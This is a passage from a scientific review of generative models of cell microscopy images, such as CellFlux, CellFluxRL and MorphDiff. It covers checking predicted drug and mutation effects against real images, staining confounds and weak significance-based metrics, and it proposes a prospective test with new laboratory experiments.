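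Networks can also be wrong by detecting differences that aren't biological. To find out how the infected and uninfected blood slides differed, Lamiable and colleagues trained a generator to turn an image from the uninfected group into one from the infected group while keeping the same cells. The changed images had paler red cells and more cells with spiky outlines, both possible signs of illness, but they also had less stain debris. Some of the uninfected slides had apparently received too much stain, and a classifier used as a reward could have learned to rely on the difference in staining.

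They then checked the real images. They trained separate networks to recognise pale and spiky cells, and confirmed that the numbers of these cells differed slightly between the groups. For the nerve cells, correcting the mutation had appeared to give more neurons with longer branches in the generated images. Measurements agreed, with a difference of about 10% in the ratio of neurons to other cells. In the generated images for low doses, cytochalasin D appeared to shrink the cytoplasm, while taxol and nocodazole appeared to expand it. CellProfiler's area measurements confirmed these effects.

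The size of a generated effect still needs checking, even when its direction is right. When a protein called NF-κB moves into the nucleus, the ratio of nuclear to cytoplasmic brightness rises. The average rise was about 0.68 in real images and 0.57 in generated ones, so the generated response was about 16% too small.

### Predictions tested by new experiments

All of these checks used real images from the same experiments that supplied the generator's training data. The checks show that the generator learned something true about those data, but predicting the outcome of an experiment that nobody has done yet is harder.

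Most tests on unseen perturbations hold out part of an existing dataset. Wang and colleagues tested their model, MorphDiff, this way on three datasets, covering 1,028 drugs, 130 genetic perturbations and another 61 drugs. MorphDiff needs to be given the cells' gene activity, measured after the perturbation. This makes its task easier than predicting an image from a drug's structure, but researchers still have to treat the cells and take the measurements.

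Wang and colleagues computed 232 CellProfiler features and reported the share that did not differ significantly between generated and real cells. This share can mislead because it depends on the number of cells as well as on the model. With 20 cells in each group, a significance test would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 90% of the time, and with 2,000 it would almost never miss it. Reporting the size of each difference, alongside the difference between two sets of real cells, would avoid this problem.

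No one appears to have tested a reward-trained model of cell images with a new laboratory experiment. Wu and colleagues evaluated CellFluxRL on existing BBBC021 images. Sun and colleagues had an expert judge their generated bone marrow images. They also trained classifiers on those images and tested them on real cells, but the cells came from the same archive as the training data. It is therefore unknown whether reward training makes a model better at predicting what a new drug does to cells.

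A direct test of CellFlux and CellFluxRL would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would choose compounds that neither model had seen, including some with unfamiliar effects, and save each model's predictions before treating any cells. They would treat the cells on new plates, with several wells per compound, and measure which model's images were closer to the real ones. The differences between wells with the same compound would give the real-data score. Using images of the most similar known drug as a baseline prediction would show whether either model did better than repeating an old result.

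The number of compounds needed depends on how much reward training helps. If CellFluxRL were closer for 75% of compounds, about 30 compounds would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. If it were closer for 60%, the experiment would need about 200 compounds, which is more than BBBC021 contains.
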